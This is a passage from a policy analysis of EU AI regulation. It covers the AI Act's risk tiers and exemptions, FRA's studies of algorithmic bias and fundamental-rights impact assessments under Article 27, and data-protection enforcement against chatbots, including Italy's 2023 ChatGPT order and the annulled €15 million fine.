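Access Now's main objection in 2021 was that human rights "cannot be put in a balance with companies' interests". Taken literally, this is too strong, because courts routinely weigh most rights against other interests, as the judges in the SyRI case did when they applied the proportionality test.

But the two kinds of weighing differ. In court, the state has to justify the interference to an independent judge, and it fails if a less intrusive method would have worked. Under the AI Act, the provider lists the risks, decides how to reduce them and judges whether what remains is acceptable, and it has an incentive to be lenient. It also does not have to ask whether a lender or a welfare office needs the system at all. Averages can also hide violations of individual rights. A system that treats 99.9% of applicants correctly looks low-risk, but the one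 in a thousand whom it rejects because of her origin has still suffered discrimination.

The groups also argued that fixed lists become outdated. They were partly right. The Commission reviews the high-risk list every year and can add to it, but a new ban requires a new law. The EU passed one in 2026, against "nudification" apps, so the list of bans can change, though slowly. General principles like those in the GDPR stay current longer because they apply to new technology from the first day. But someone has to go to court to find out what they mean, and Day and colleagues concede that case-by-case litigation has not been effective at preventing violations.

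Under the Commission's draft, every system with a listed use was high-risk, and providers could not classify their own systems otherwise. In 2020, fourteen governments had already urged the Commission to make high risk the exception. Access Now replied that the purpose of identifying risks was to protect people, not to keep the list short. The final text, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, lets a provider exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or a preparatory task for a human assessment. The Commission's guidance gives harmless examples, such as software that translates benefit applications. But the word "preparatory" is dangerous because a provider could describe almost any score as preparation for an official's decision, just as SCHUFA described its scores as information for banks. If the provider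 succeeds, the deployer's duties disappear as well.

The Act has a good safeguard against this, which critics tend to mention less. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Credit scoring is profiling, as the SCHUFA judges noted, and most other systems that rank individuals probably profile people too. For listed systems that don't, outsiders depend on the provider's entry in the public register. In a February 2026 appeal published by Access Now, rights groups opposed the Commission's proposal to delete the duty to register these systems.

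Defenders of the tiers have a strong practical argument. Access Now's original proposal would have required an impact assessment for every application in every domain, including spam filters and song recommendation software. With at most 25 officials in a country, nobody would read most of these assessments, and the dangerous systems would be harder to find among them. Any regulator has to set priorities, and with the tiers those priorities are at least public.

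Rights also do little for people who cannot use them. Few applicants would pursue a credit agency for five years, as OQ did, and the parents in the childcare scandal had legal rights, but the courts kept ruling against them. A product regulator can take a biased system off the market for everyone, including people who never suspected the bias. But it needs staff and political support to do that, so weak enforcement is a problem for both models. On balance, the loan applicant is best served by having both laws. The stronger objections to the AI Act are that it gives people so few claims when its preventive controls fail, and that it exempts some of the most powerful users.

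### Migration, policing and national security

The Act's bans hardly apply to migration control. It treats lie detectors, risk assessments of travellers and tools for examining asylum applications as high-risk instead of banning them. According to the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, the high-risk list leaves out other border technology, including fingerprint scanners and software that forecasts migration and could help authorities intercept people. AI in the EU's large migration and border databases, such as Eurodac, which stores asylum seekers' fingerprints, does not have to comply until the end of 2030. The coalition's *A dangerous precedent* objects that this creates a separate and weaker set of rules for migrants.

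Police and migration authorities are also exempt from most of the publicity requirements. They register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that only regulators can see, and they do not publish summaries of their impact assessments. Some secrecy has a good reason, since a smuggler could learn from a detailed description how to avoid detection, but this does not justify hiding that a system exists. The Dutch state made a similar argument for secrecy about SyRI, and the court wanted other safeguards to compensate for the lack of transparency.

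The national security exemption is even broader, since it removes every duty in the Act, for private contractors as well as intelligence services. Governments can cite the EU treaty, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The coalition replies that the Court of Justice requires governments to justify such exceptions case by case, and fears that a government could exempt a mass-surveillance system by declaring it a matter of national security.

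That fear is reasonable, but Day and colleagues go too far in calling the result a "rights-free zone". The European Convention on Human Rights still applies, and the Strasbourg court ruled under it against Britain's mass interception of communications in 2021. The exemption does remove the AI Act's requirements to test, document and register systems before anyone uses them. People are left to find out about secret surveillance and challenge it afterwards, which a law on AI was supposed to improve.

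### The verdicts of 2024 and later scholarship

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The same day, Access Now's *The EU AI Act* (2024) described it as "an unambitious piece of product safety legislation", full of loopholes after lobbying by industry and police. Common Dreams reported that Daniel Leufer, an Access Now analyst, called the Act a failure for human rights and a victory for industry and police.

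The wider coalition's analysis of 3 April is almost as critical but more useful, because it compares the law with the earlier demands. The coalition credits campaigners with the impact assessments and the requirement that public bodies register the systems they use. It also welcomes the accessibility requirements and regards the partial bans as a sign that the EU is prepared to draw red lines. By that count, the groups won partial concessions on most of their nine demands but none in full. For organisations facing both industry lobbyists and interior ministries, this was a better result than the headlines suggested. Access Now itself promised to work for the strongest possible implementation.

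Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, warn that combining product safety with fundamental rights protection can fail if officials ignore how differently the two traditions operate. One of their concerns is path dependence, meaning that institutions with decades of experience in product safety may keep treating everything as a product. For example, a market inspector who knows how to deal with a toy that contains too much lead may not be able to tell when a hiring tool violates human dignity.

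Legal Theory Blog's *Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act* (2026) presents a more hopeful article by Marion Ho-Dac of Artois University. She thinks the Act may be creating a "human rights risk-based approach", based on a new legal concept, the risk of harm to fundamental rights. On this view, a provider would have to treat possible discrimination as seriously as a possible electric shock, and reduce it before the product goes on sale. The idea answers the complaint that rights come into play only after the damage is done. Its weakness is that, while engineers can estimate how often a plug will fail, there is no agreed way to measure how much discrimination is in a system or to decide how much is too much.

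## How the EU rights agency studies AI and measures its effects on rights

The AI Act requires companies and public bodies to assess risks to fundamental rights, but it does not say how to measure them. FRA, the EU's rights agency, was working on this problem before the Commission proposed the Act. Unlike a data protection authority, FRA cannot force anyone to give it access to their software, so it has relied on interviews with people who build or use AI and on experiments with its own algorithms.

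### What builders and users of AI know about rights

For *Getting the Future Right* (2020), FRA conducted just over 100 interviews in Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Spain. Most were with officials and company staff who worked with AI in social benefits, policing, health care or advertising. The chapter *Fundamental rights impact assessment* covers what interviewees tested before using a system and who controlled the tasks it affected. They had mostly checked whether the software worked and complied with data-protection law. They knew about privacy and, to some extent, discrimination, but little about other rights.

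FRA studied the question again after the AI Act passed, in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Between summer 2024 and early 2025, researchers held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Twenty-six were with organisations that built or used AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement or public benefits, and twelve were with outside experts. They also spoke to 18 members of the public.

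None of the 26 organisations assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They were more aware of discrimination than FRA's interviewees had been in 2020, but this awareness did not always change what they did. One organisation that used AI in recruitment had measured bias by gender and age but did not introduce any new policies or procedures afterwards.

Most of them overlooked the right most relevant to their own work. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, nobody in law enforcement the presumption of innocence, and nobody in public benefits the right to social security. One company made software that identifies asylum seekers' dialects, and officials use the software to check where applicants come from. The company's representative saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later said that the result might influence the asylum decision. An expert said that if the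 software gets the dialect wrong, officials will presume that the applicant is lying.

The people affected often knew very little about the AI being used. Two organisations used AI to search for information about asylum seekers' countries of origin, and both said applicants were not told. One user of a tool that assesses children's reading said a letter to parents described the tool's analyses as "completely objective". Another user of such a tool thought it might underrate children who spoke a different language at home.

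Many interviewees relied on human oversight as a safeguard. FRA warns that it cannot be the only one, because people tend to trust a computer's output too much and have biases of their own. Testing for discrimination was also difficult, since employers usually have no data on applicants' ethnicity. One recruitment company used nationality instead. This is awkward after the Dutch childcare scandal, in which officials used nationality to select people for checks, although the company used it to test whether its software was unfair.

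### The predictive-policing simulation

FRA's *Bias in algorithms* (2022) describes two experiments. One simulated predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. FRA explains that if police go only to the area the software picks, they will mainly detect crime there. This creates a feedback loop, because the new records go back into the software and seem to confirm its choice.

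A simplified example with invented figures shows how it works. A city has two districts, North and South, with 200 offences each per month. The police have 20 patrols, and each patrol records five offences a month wherever it goes. Last month, 11 patrols happened to be in North and 9 in South, so the police recorded 55 offences in North and 45 in South. The software now moves two patrols every month to the district with more recorded crime.

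| Month | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Recorded in North | Recorded in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 9 | 55 | 45 |
| 1 | 13 | 7 | 65 | 35 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 75 | 25 |
| 3 | 17 | 3 | 85 | 15 |
| 4 | 19 | 1 | 95 | 5 |

After four months, the records show 19 times as much crime in North as in the other district, although the two are equally dangerous. A police chief who compared the predictions with the records would conclude that the software had been right every month.

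The outcome depends heavily on the rule for moving patrols. If the software instead divided them in proportion to recorded crime, North would keep 11 patrols and South 9 indefinitely, so the error would persist without growing.

Reports from residents can break the loop because they do not depend on where the patrols are. Suppose residents of each district report 40 further offences a month and the software divides patrols in proportion to all recorded crime. The gap between the districts nearly halves every month. But if people in South distrust the police and report only 20 offences, while people in North report 60, the software will gradually move to 15 patrols in North and 5 in South. South would then have too little protection, and people in North would face more stops and arrests for the same behaviour.

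FRA's simulation examined complications such as low and uneven reporting of crime and differences in how easily police detect it, according to *EU Fundamental Rights Agency report on AI algorithm biases*. FRA concluded that feedback loops could lead police to target ethnic minorities disproportionately. It wanted organisations to assess algorithms that support decisions about people, both before deployment and regularly afterwards. A single check at the start is not enough because, in the example, the software's choice looks almost harmless in the first month.

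The simulation shows that a feedback loop can arise, but it is weak evidence about any particular police force because real commanders consider much more than a software forecast. FRA acknowledged that "a purely computer-based simple simulation cannot reflect reality and all its complexities", in a passage quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

### The tests of offensive-speech detectors

For the other experiment, FRA commissioned detectors of offensive speech for English, German and Italian. Online platforms use similar software to find posts they may want to remove. The researchers trained the detectors on existing collections of posts that people had labelled as offensive or harmless. They then varied the group mentioned in short test sentences, for example by replacing "Christian" with "Muslim", and compared the detectors' scores.

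The detectors sometimes rated harmless statements such as "I am Muslim" or "I am Jewish" as offensive, probably because these words often appear in hateful posts and the software learns to treat them as a warning sign. In German and Italian, where many words for people have a masculine and a feminine form, the score could also depend on which form the sentence used. IOI's *FRA report on artificial intelligence and discrimination* summarises the experiment as an analysis of both ethnic and gender bias. A platform that deleted posts based on such scores could remove harmless posts by the people it meant to protect.

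This experiment is more realistic than the policing simulation because the detectors were working software and the training posts were real. But FRA did not test the systems that large platforms use, which may perform better or worse.

The study's detectors included fairly simple statistical models, which were also biased. In its 2025 report, FRA used this finding to argue for a broad definition of AI under the AI Act. It criticised the Commission's guidelines for leaving out some simpler systems, because these can affect people just as much as complex ones.

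### How common are biased systems?

FRA's studies cannot answer this question. The experiments used algorithms built for the purpose, and the interviewees were not a representative sample. FRA also promised the interviewees anonymity, so nobody can check the 2025 findings against particular systems.

The interviews may even give too favourable a picture. FRA found it hard to recruit participants, perhaps because organisations were wary while the new law was still unclear. Those that agreed may have been more confident about their systems than those that refused. But the interviews took place before most of the relevant duties applied and before official guidance on them existed, so practice may have improved since.

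Nobody has a good count of high-risk systems. FRA cites a 2023 review of more than 100 AI systems in companies by the Munich organisation appliedAI, which classified 18% as high-risk and could not classify about 40%. The review came out before lawmakers had settled the final text of the AI Act, and it does not show how many of the systems were biased.

In 2022 FRA said that research on biased algorithms "still lacks a tangible evidence base", and three years later it was still asking governments to fund one. The most detailed evidence about a real European system is still the kind the Dutch regulator obtained by visiting the tax offices and demanding the scorecards. FRA has no power to do this, so it can describe how harm might arise and how poorly organisations look for it, but not how often harm occurs.

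### What Article 27 requires

In 2020 FRA called for mandatory impact assessments covering all fundamental rights. Article 27 of the AI Act requires such assessments from some deployers of high-risk systems: public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness, and insurers that use it to assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. Systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, are exempt.

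Deployers must complete the assessment before they first use the system and update it if the facts change. In similar cases they may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. The EU postponed the start of this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

A hypothetical city has 300 supported flats for homeless people and receives 2,000 applications a year. It wants to use software that ranks applicants by how urgently they need a flat, by scoring their answers to questions about their health, addictions and experiences of violence. The assessment has six required parts.

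| What Article 27 asks for | What the city might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | Deciding who gets a supported flat |
| How long and how often | Three years, for about 2,000 applications a year |
| Who is likely to be affected | Homeless adults, 400 of whom barely speak the local language |
| Specific risks of harm | The software may overlook people in urgent need, and some questions may cause distress |
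| Human oversight | A caseworker reviews the ranking before the city offers anyone a flat |
| What happens if the risks materialise | Applicants can complain, and the head of housing can suspend the system |

The city then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. A summary goes into the EU's public database, except in policing, migration, asylum and border control.

These questions would make most of the organisations FRA interviewed think harder than they had before, but they do not require the city to ask whether it needs the software at all. FRA's own four-step method does require this. The assessor first describes the system, the people affected, and the risks and possible safeguards, then judges whether the interference with rights is necessary and proportionate, compared with ways of reaching the same goal without AI. Here the alternative might be two more caseworkers.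 The last step resembles the proportionality test that judges apply, and without it an assessment can become a list of safeguards for a decision already taken. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, says that an assessment must inform the decision to use a system.

The duty also has a limited scope. A private company that uses AI to rank job applicants does not have to do an assessment unless it provides public services, even though hiring tools are high-risk and FRA found serious gaps in recruiters' understanding of them. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises both this scope and the lack of procedural safeguards. The Act's preamble encourages deployers to consult affected people, but Article 27 does not require it, so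 the city could complete the form without speaking to any homeless people.

Article 27 also does not prevent the city from going ahead after a bad result. The city must notify the authority but does not need its approval. The GDPR is stricter, because an organisation that finds a high risk to people's data and cannot reduce it must consult the regulator before it starts. Other laws, including those against discrimination, would still apply to the city's system, but someone would have to enforce them. FRA therefore regards self-assessment as useful only if independent bodies with enough money and expertise also check what deployers do.

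### The draft questionnaire

On 16 November 2026, the Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to complete for a fundamental rights impact assessment. The AI Office, the Commission's department for the Act, wrote it with input from FRA, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The draft follows the list in Article 27 and comes with a notice explaining who must do an assessment and when. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office also asked for volunteers among deployers to try the draft on one of their systems. The Commission plans to turn the final version into an online tool.

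ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, had asked for meaningful public consultation while the Commission was developing the questionnaire. Two months of comments on a finished draft only partly meets that request, though the trial with real systems could be more useful. In a Dutch trial of a similar assessment, some government bodies lacked the necessary expertise.

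Many of FRA's interviewees wanted a template or checklist. One user of AI in asylum procedures said it would help raise risks they might otherwise overlook. FRA wanted guidance to cover privacy, equality and access to a remedy in every case, and to give practical examples of other rights for each field. Such examples would probably help more than a checklist's questions, because a school that has never thought about the right to education may not think of it when answering a question about "specific risks of harm".

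### A scale without numbers

Once a deployer has listed the risks, it still has to decide how serious they are. In May 2026, the Commission's research department published one method for doing this, meant for scientists who apply for EU money. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) presents the method as ethics advice, and a legal notice states that it is not official EU guidance. The method is separate from the draft questionnaire, but Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, also advised FRA on the design of a template at a meeting in Vienna in October 2024, according to DigiMed's *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI* (2025).

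The method rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) lists four factors: the likelihood of harm, its severity, the number of people exposed, and the difficulty of repairing the damage. The method uses no numerical scores, and researchers do not average the results across rights.

The ban on averaging is sensible. If the city scored risks from one point for low to four for very high, a system with low risks to three rights and a very high risk to a fourth would average 1.75, which is below medium. The three low scores would hide the very high one, but storing a person's data safely doesn't make up for discriminating against her. Leaving out numbers also avoids false precision, since nobody can show that a high risk is exactly three times as serious as a low one.

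Mantelero's note also explains why a data-protection assessment is no substitute for a fundamental-rights assessment. In theory it should cover other rights too, but in practice assessors pay them little attention. This agrees with what FRA heard in its interviews. In October 2026, the Catalan data protection authority released free software that also uses four levels for each right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The approach may therefore spread well beyond research projects.

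### Can a city grade harm to equality or dignity?

Equality is the easier of the two to assess, because the city can count the software's errors. Suppose caseworkers interview a sample of applicants and compare their own conclusions with the software's. They find that the software overlooks 10% of people in urgent need who speak the local language well, but 20% of those who barely speak it. The harm is fairly likely, could affect up to 400 people a year, may leave them on the street for another winter, and is hard to correct once the flats are full. A grade of "high" or "very high" seems right. If the city then provides interpreters and the 20% falls to 11%, it can justify a lower grade. The scale is useful here because it shows whether a safeguard has worked.

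Even so, the result depends on what the city compares. If people who barely speak the language need flats more often, a report that both groups receive flats at the same rate would sound fair but hide the problem. A user of a recruitment system told FRA that with ten other measures of bias "you can tell 10 different stories".

Counting the people affected causes another difficulty. If only four applicants a year barely spoke the language, the grade might drop because the harm would reach far fewer people, but each of the four would still have the same right to equal treatment. The number of victims is a good reason to deal with one problem before another, but it does not make discrimination against a small group more acceptable.

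Harm to dignity is hard to rate on this scale. To get a flat, applicants have to tell a computer about violence or addiction, and those who report the worst circumstances go to the top of the list. The likelihood and the number of people affected are clear, since this happens to all 2,000 applicants every year, but assessors might disagree about how bad it is. One might choose "low" because caseworkers already ask the same questions, while another might choose "very high" because the software makes people compete by describing their suffering and then reduces them to a rank. No test on a sample of applicants could settle this, although the city would learn a lot by asking them.

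The Charter also calls dignity inviolable, so a violation cannot be offset by shorter waiting times or better use of flats. FRA points out that deployers can assess risks to rights, but only courts can ultimately decide whether a violation has occurred. A grade for dignity is therefore best used as a warning for the city to look more closely, and the written reasons matter more than the grade. If the city concludes that the questioning itself degrades people, it should drop the questions, even if every other right on the form is rated low risk.

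## Data protection authorities and chatbots, from Italy's 2023 ChatGPT order onward

FRA can only advise, but data protection authorities can order a company to stop using people's data. On 30 March 2023 Italy's authority, the Garante, gave such an order to OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and the EU was more than a year away from adopting the AI Act. The order led OpenAI to change the service within weeks. A court in Rome overturned the €15 million fine that followed because it decided that Ireland had jurisdiction over the case.

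### The order and the return of ChatGPT

The Garante acted after press reports of a software fault. On 20 March 2023 the fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed the names, email addresses and last four digits of payment cards of some subscribers, possibly including 440 in Italy. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later fined OpenAI, officials then examined the whole service and suspected four breaches. OpenAI had not properly told people that it was using their data, and it seemed to have no legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people. Nothing stopped children under 13 from signing up, although OpenAI's terms excluded them.

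The Garante's president issued the order alone under an urgency procedure, and the other members confirmed it on 8 April. OpenAI had to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy and, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, report within 20 days on the steps it had taken. The order covered only data processing, but a chatbot cannot answer without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

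OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. On 11 April, the authority offered to suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven of nine conditions (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023).

| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 1. Explain the use of data for training, to non-users as well | Published a new privacy policy and help pages |
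| 2. Let non-users object to training | Put a form online for people in Europe |
| 3. Correct false personal data or, if that is impossible, erase them | Accepted requests, but said it was still researching correction |
| 4. Show the privacy policy before registration | Added links |
| 5. Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training | Chose "legitimate interest" |
| 6. Let users object to training on their conversations | Provided an opt-out form |
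| 7. Ask users their age | Refused new accounts to under-13s and asked teenagers to confirm parental consent |
| 8. Plan real age checks by 31 May and start them by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an age-checking company |
| 9. Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante by 15 May | Gave a newspaper interview and bought space in two papers, without agreement |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day. OpenAI did not have to delete the web pages it had copied or retrain any model, but people who had never used ChatGPT gained a way to object to training. OpenAI later confirmed that it had not offered them one before.

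### The legal basis for training

The GDPR forbids any use of personal data without one of six legal bases. Consent is impractical for training, because a company that copies billions of web pages cannot ask everyone named on them. A contract cannot cover people who never signed up. That leaves legitimate interest, under which a company may use data without asking if it has a good reason and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. OpenAI relied on this basis for its models. It told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

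The Garante never decided whether legitimate interest could justify this. It found only that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal basis before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company's lawyers began documenting one in January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. OpenAI argued that it had released a research preview, and that EU law began to apply only when Europeans discovered it and used it as a service. The Garante replied that the law's application depends on a company's decision to offer a service, and that OpenAI had offered ChatGPT to the whole world.

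In December 2024, at the Irish authority's request, the EDPB addressed the wider question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which sets out a three-step test. Suppose a developer wants to train a chatbot on a local forum where a teacher complained about her landlord under her own name in 2012. The developer must first identify an interest that is lawful, precise and real, and the EDPB accepts that building a conversational assistant can be one. It must then show that it needs the data and could not reach its goal less intrusively, for example by removing names.

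The last step is to weigh the developer's interest against the teacher's. Regulators should ask whether she could reasonably expect this use, considering whether the post was public, what privacy settings the forum offered and whether she knows the post is still online. She could hardly have foreseen chatbots in 2012, which counts in her favour. If her interest outweighs the developer's, the developer can add protections beyond those the law requires and weigh the interests again.

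If the teacher had mentioned her depression, the developer would face stricter rules, because the GDPR gives health data special protection. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that the EDPB left such data out of the Opinion. This is a serious gap, since any large copy of the web contains much information about people's health, religion and politics.

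The EDPB has since moved closer to accepting large-scale scraping, the automated copying of websites, provided that developers take precautions. In July 2026 it adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, the draft treats consent as generally unworkable at this scale and legitimate interest as the main legal basis. Developers might not have to contact each person if that would take disproportionate effort, but they must publish detailed notices and let people opt out before collection. The teacher would benefit only if she learned in time that a developer was about to copy the forum.

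### False statements about real people

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, so it can produce a fluent biography of a real person that is partly or wholly false. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected.

Noyb, a Vienna privacy group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed two complaints about false information ChatGPT gave about people. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, said that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The second, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who asked ChatGPT who he was and was told that he had murdered two of his sons. The answer mixed this false claim with correct details, including his home town and the number of his children, so a neighbour might well have believed it.

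OpenAI told the Garante that no language model can be fully accurate and that it warned users about mistakes. The EDPB had set up a task force in April 2023 to coordinate national authorities' investigations of ChatGPT. In its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), the regulators accepted that OpenAI trained its models to generate text and not necessarily to supply facts, but said users were likely to treat the answers as facts. They therefore considered warnings useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). The report gave only preliminary views and did not set an acceptable error rate.

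The regulators were right that warnings are not enough. Holmen's problem was other people believing the answer, and small print does little to prevent that. It is less clear what OpenAI should do instead. A bank can correct a customer's birth date in its records, but a model has no entry for Holmen that someone could edit. OpenAI says it first tries to correct an error through further training and, if that fails, blocks information about the person from ChatGPT's answers. Blocking works against a false murder story, but it also hides correct information, which a politician or a business owner may want people to find.

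### Erasure, and when a model is anonymous

Erasure raises the same difficulty. OpenAI described its model to the Garante as strings of numbers, not a database. If someone asks OpenAI to erase their data, the company keeps that data out of ChatGPT's answers and out of the training of future models, but does not change the existing model.

Whether this is enough depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not store any. The EDPB rejected this as a general rule in Opinion 28/2024. It considers a model anonymous only if personal data about the people whose data trained it is very unlikely either to be extracted from the model or to appear in its answers, whether or not the user wanted it. Regulators must decide case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably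 likely to use to obtain such data.

For example, a tester might type the first half of the teacher's complaint. If the model completes it with her street and her landlord's name, the model is not anonymous. If experts try the best known methods on thousands of such texts and extract no personal information, the developer has a good case that the model is anonymous. By this standard, a narrow model that sorts invoices could be anonymous, but a general chatbot almost certainly is not, because users expect it to answer questions about living politicians.

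Under the July 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation, whether data is anonymous still depends on context. The Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026) explains that data may still be personal if someone can single out a record, link it to other data or infer something about an individual.

Whether a model is anonymous matters a great deal if its developer trained it unlawfully. A hospital that buys a model that is not anonymous should check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. A regulator could hold a failure to check against the hospital. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not make later use unlawful. A developer could therefore break the law in training and still keep the model. Regulators can still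 penalise the training itself. The possible measures listed in CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* include erasing the dataset and ordering the developer to retrain the model, and either could cost the developer far more than a fine.

### Children's access

Until the Garante intervened, anyone could open a ChatGPT account without stating their age. OpenAI argued that its service was not aimed at children and that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age checks. The Garante replied that OpenAI's own terms required a parent's permission for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's legal basis for processing users' data was its contract with them, but without age checks it could not show that its contracts with teenagers were valid. The Garante dropped a further charge under the GDPR's rule on children's consent because OpenAI was not relying on consent.

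Asking for a date of birth does not stop a child who lies. OpenAI planned stricter checks with Yoti. Users could show an identity document, use a credit card, or take a selfie from which software estimated their age with an average error of 1.79 years. That is accurate enough to tell an eight-year-old from an adult, but not to enforce a minimum age of 13, since many 12-year-olds would pass. Age checks meant to protect people's data also require them to hand over more sensitive data. Yoti reduced this problem by sending OpenAI only a session number and the result.

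### The fine and the one-stop-shop rule

The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges in January 2024, decided the case on 2 November and published the result on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of the company's worldwide revenue in 2023 (the legal maximum is 4%). Of this, €9 million was for the missing legal basis, poor information and lack of age checks, and €320,000 was for failing to report the March 2023 data leak to the Garante. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for an inadequate campaign to inform people about their rights. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign.

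The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The judges examined only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The objection rested on the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. A data protection authority can normally act on whatever affects people in its country. But if a company operates across borders and has its main or only EU establishment in one member state, that state's authority leads the case and the others work through it. A company with no establishment in the EU must deal with each national authority separately.

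OpenAI created an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, days after the data leak. The Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Italian charges and almost nine months before the fine. The Garante accepted that Ireland was now responsible for anything still going on. It therefore sent the Irish authority the questions about accuracy and about whether legitimate interest could justify training. But it kept jurisdiction over the breaches it considered complete before February 2024, such as the launch without a documented legal basis.

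The court rejected this division, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains. The court relied on a 2019 opinion in which the EDPB said that if a company sets up a main EU establishment during a case, the case moves to the authority there. The Garante read this as covering only continuing breaches, because the EDPB had written that the issue arises "mainly" with those. The judges thought "mainly" implied that the rule covered other breaches too. They also thought it illogical to decide who may hear a case by first deciding what kind of breach had occurred. In their view, the Garante could have kept the case only if it had issued a final decision before the Irish subsidiary was recognised, or if an exception applied, such as an urgent need to act or a purely local problem. The judges split the legal costs because the question was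 new.

The court's rule is clear and easy to apply, and other national authorities had already handed their ChatGPT files to Ireland. But the rule lets a company move an investigation to another country by opening an office there after the alleged breach. ADVANT Nctm, a law firm, advises AI companies to treat the choice of country and the speed of recognition as strategic decisions. The judgment gives no reason to doubt the 2023 order, because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU then.

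The accusations remain unresolved. In June 2026, more than three years after the events, the law firm ADVANT Nctm expected the Irish authority to take them up.

### Was this Europe's only fine for generative AI?

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the OpenAI decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action covering the period when generative AI reached the public.

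That overlooks Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend or partner. In February 2023, two months before the ChatGPT order, the Garante told its American developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million because, at the time of that order, the company lacked a legal basis for the processing, adequate information for users and age checks. These breaches fell in the same months as OpenAI's. The article is right in its narrower claim that no other European authority had published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT, though Spain, France, Poland and several German states had all opened investigations.

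In July 2026 the Garante also fined the operator of Character.AI, a service on which users chat with invented characters, €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The company's failings included poor information, weak protection of minors and a delay in appointing a representative in the EU. Only companies without an EU establishment need a representative, so Character.AI could not use OpenAI's defence.

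| Service | What the authority did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | Italy restricted it in February 2023 | €5 million fine in 2025 |
| ChatGPT | Italy restricted it in March 2023 | Changes within a month; €15 million fine annulled in 2026 |
| Meta's AI models | Ireland pressed for a pause in June 2024 | Training resumed in May 2025 with more safeguards |
| Grok | Ireland went to court in August 2024 | X gave up using the disputed posts |
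| DeepSeek | Italy restricted it in January 2025 | Still restricted in March 2026 |
| Character.AI | Italy investigated | €158,000 fine in July 2026 |

The Irish authority achieved a good deal in its cases without imposing fines. Meta had planned to train its models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. After talks with the authority, it delayed the plan for almost a year, then went ahead with clearer notices, a better way for users to object, and measures to remove identifying details. Noyb, which had filed complaints in eleven countries, wanted Meta to ask users for consent but did not get this. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop the training.

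The action over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first in which a lead data protection authority used its urgent court powers against an AI company. Grok was trained on posts from the social network X, which promised the Irish High Court not to use posts it had collected from Europeans between May and August 2024. The promise did not cover later posts, and the Irish authority opened a new inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

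DeepSeek, a Chinese company, told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Clearview AI had used a similar defence against its fines, which regulators have struggled to collect. An order against a chatbot can at least keep it out of national app stores.

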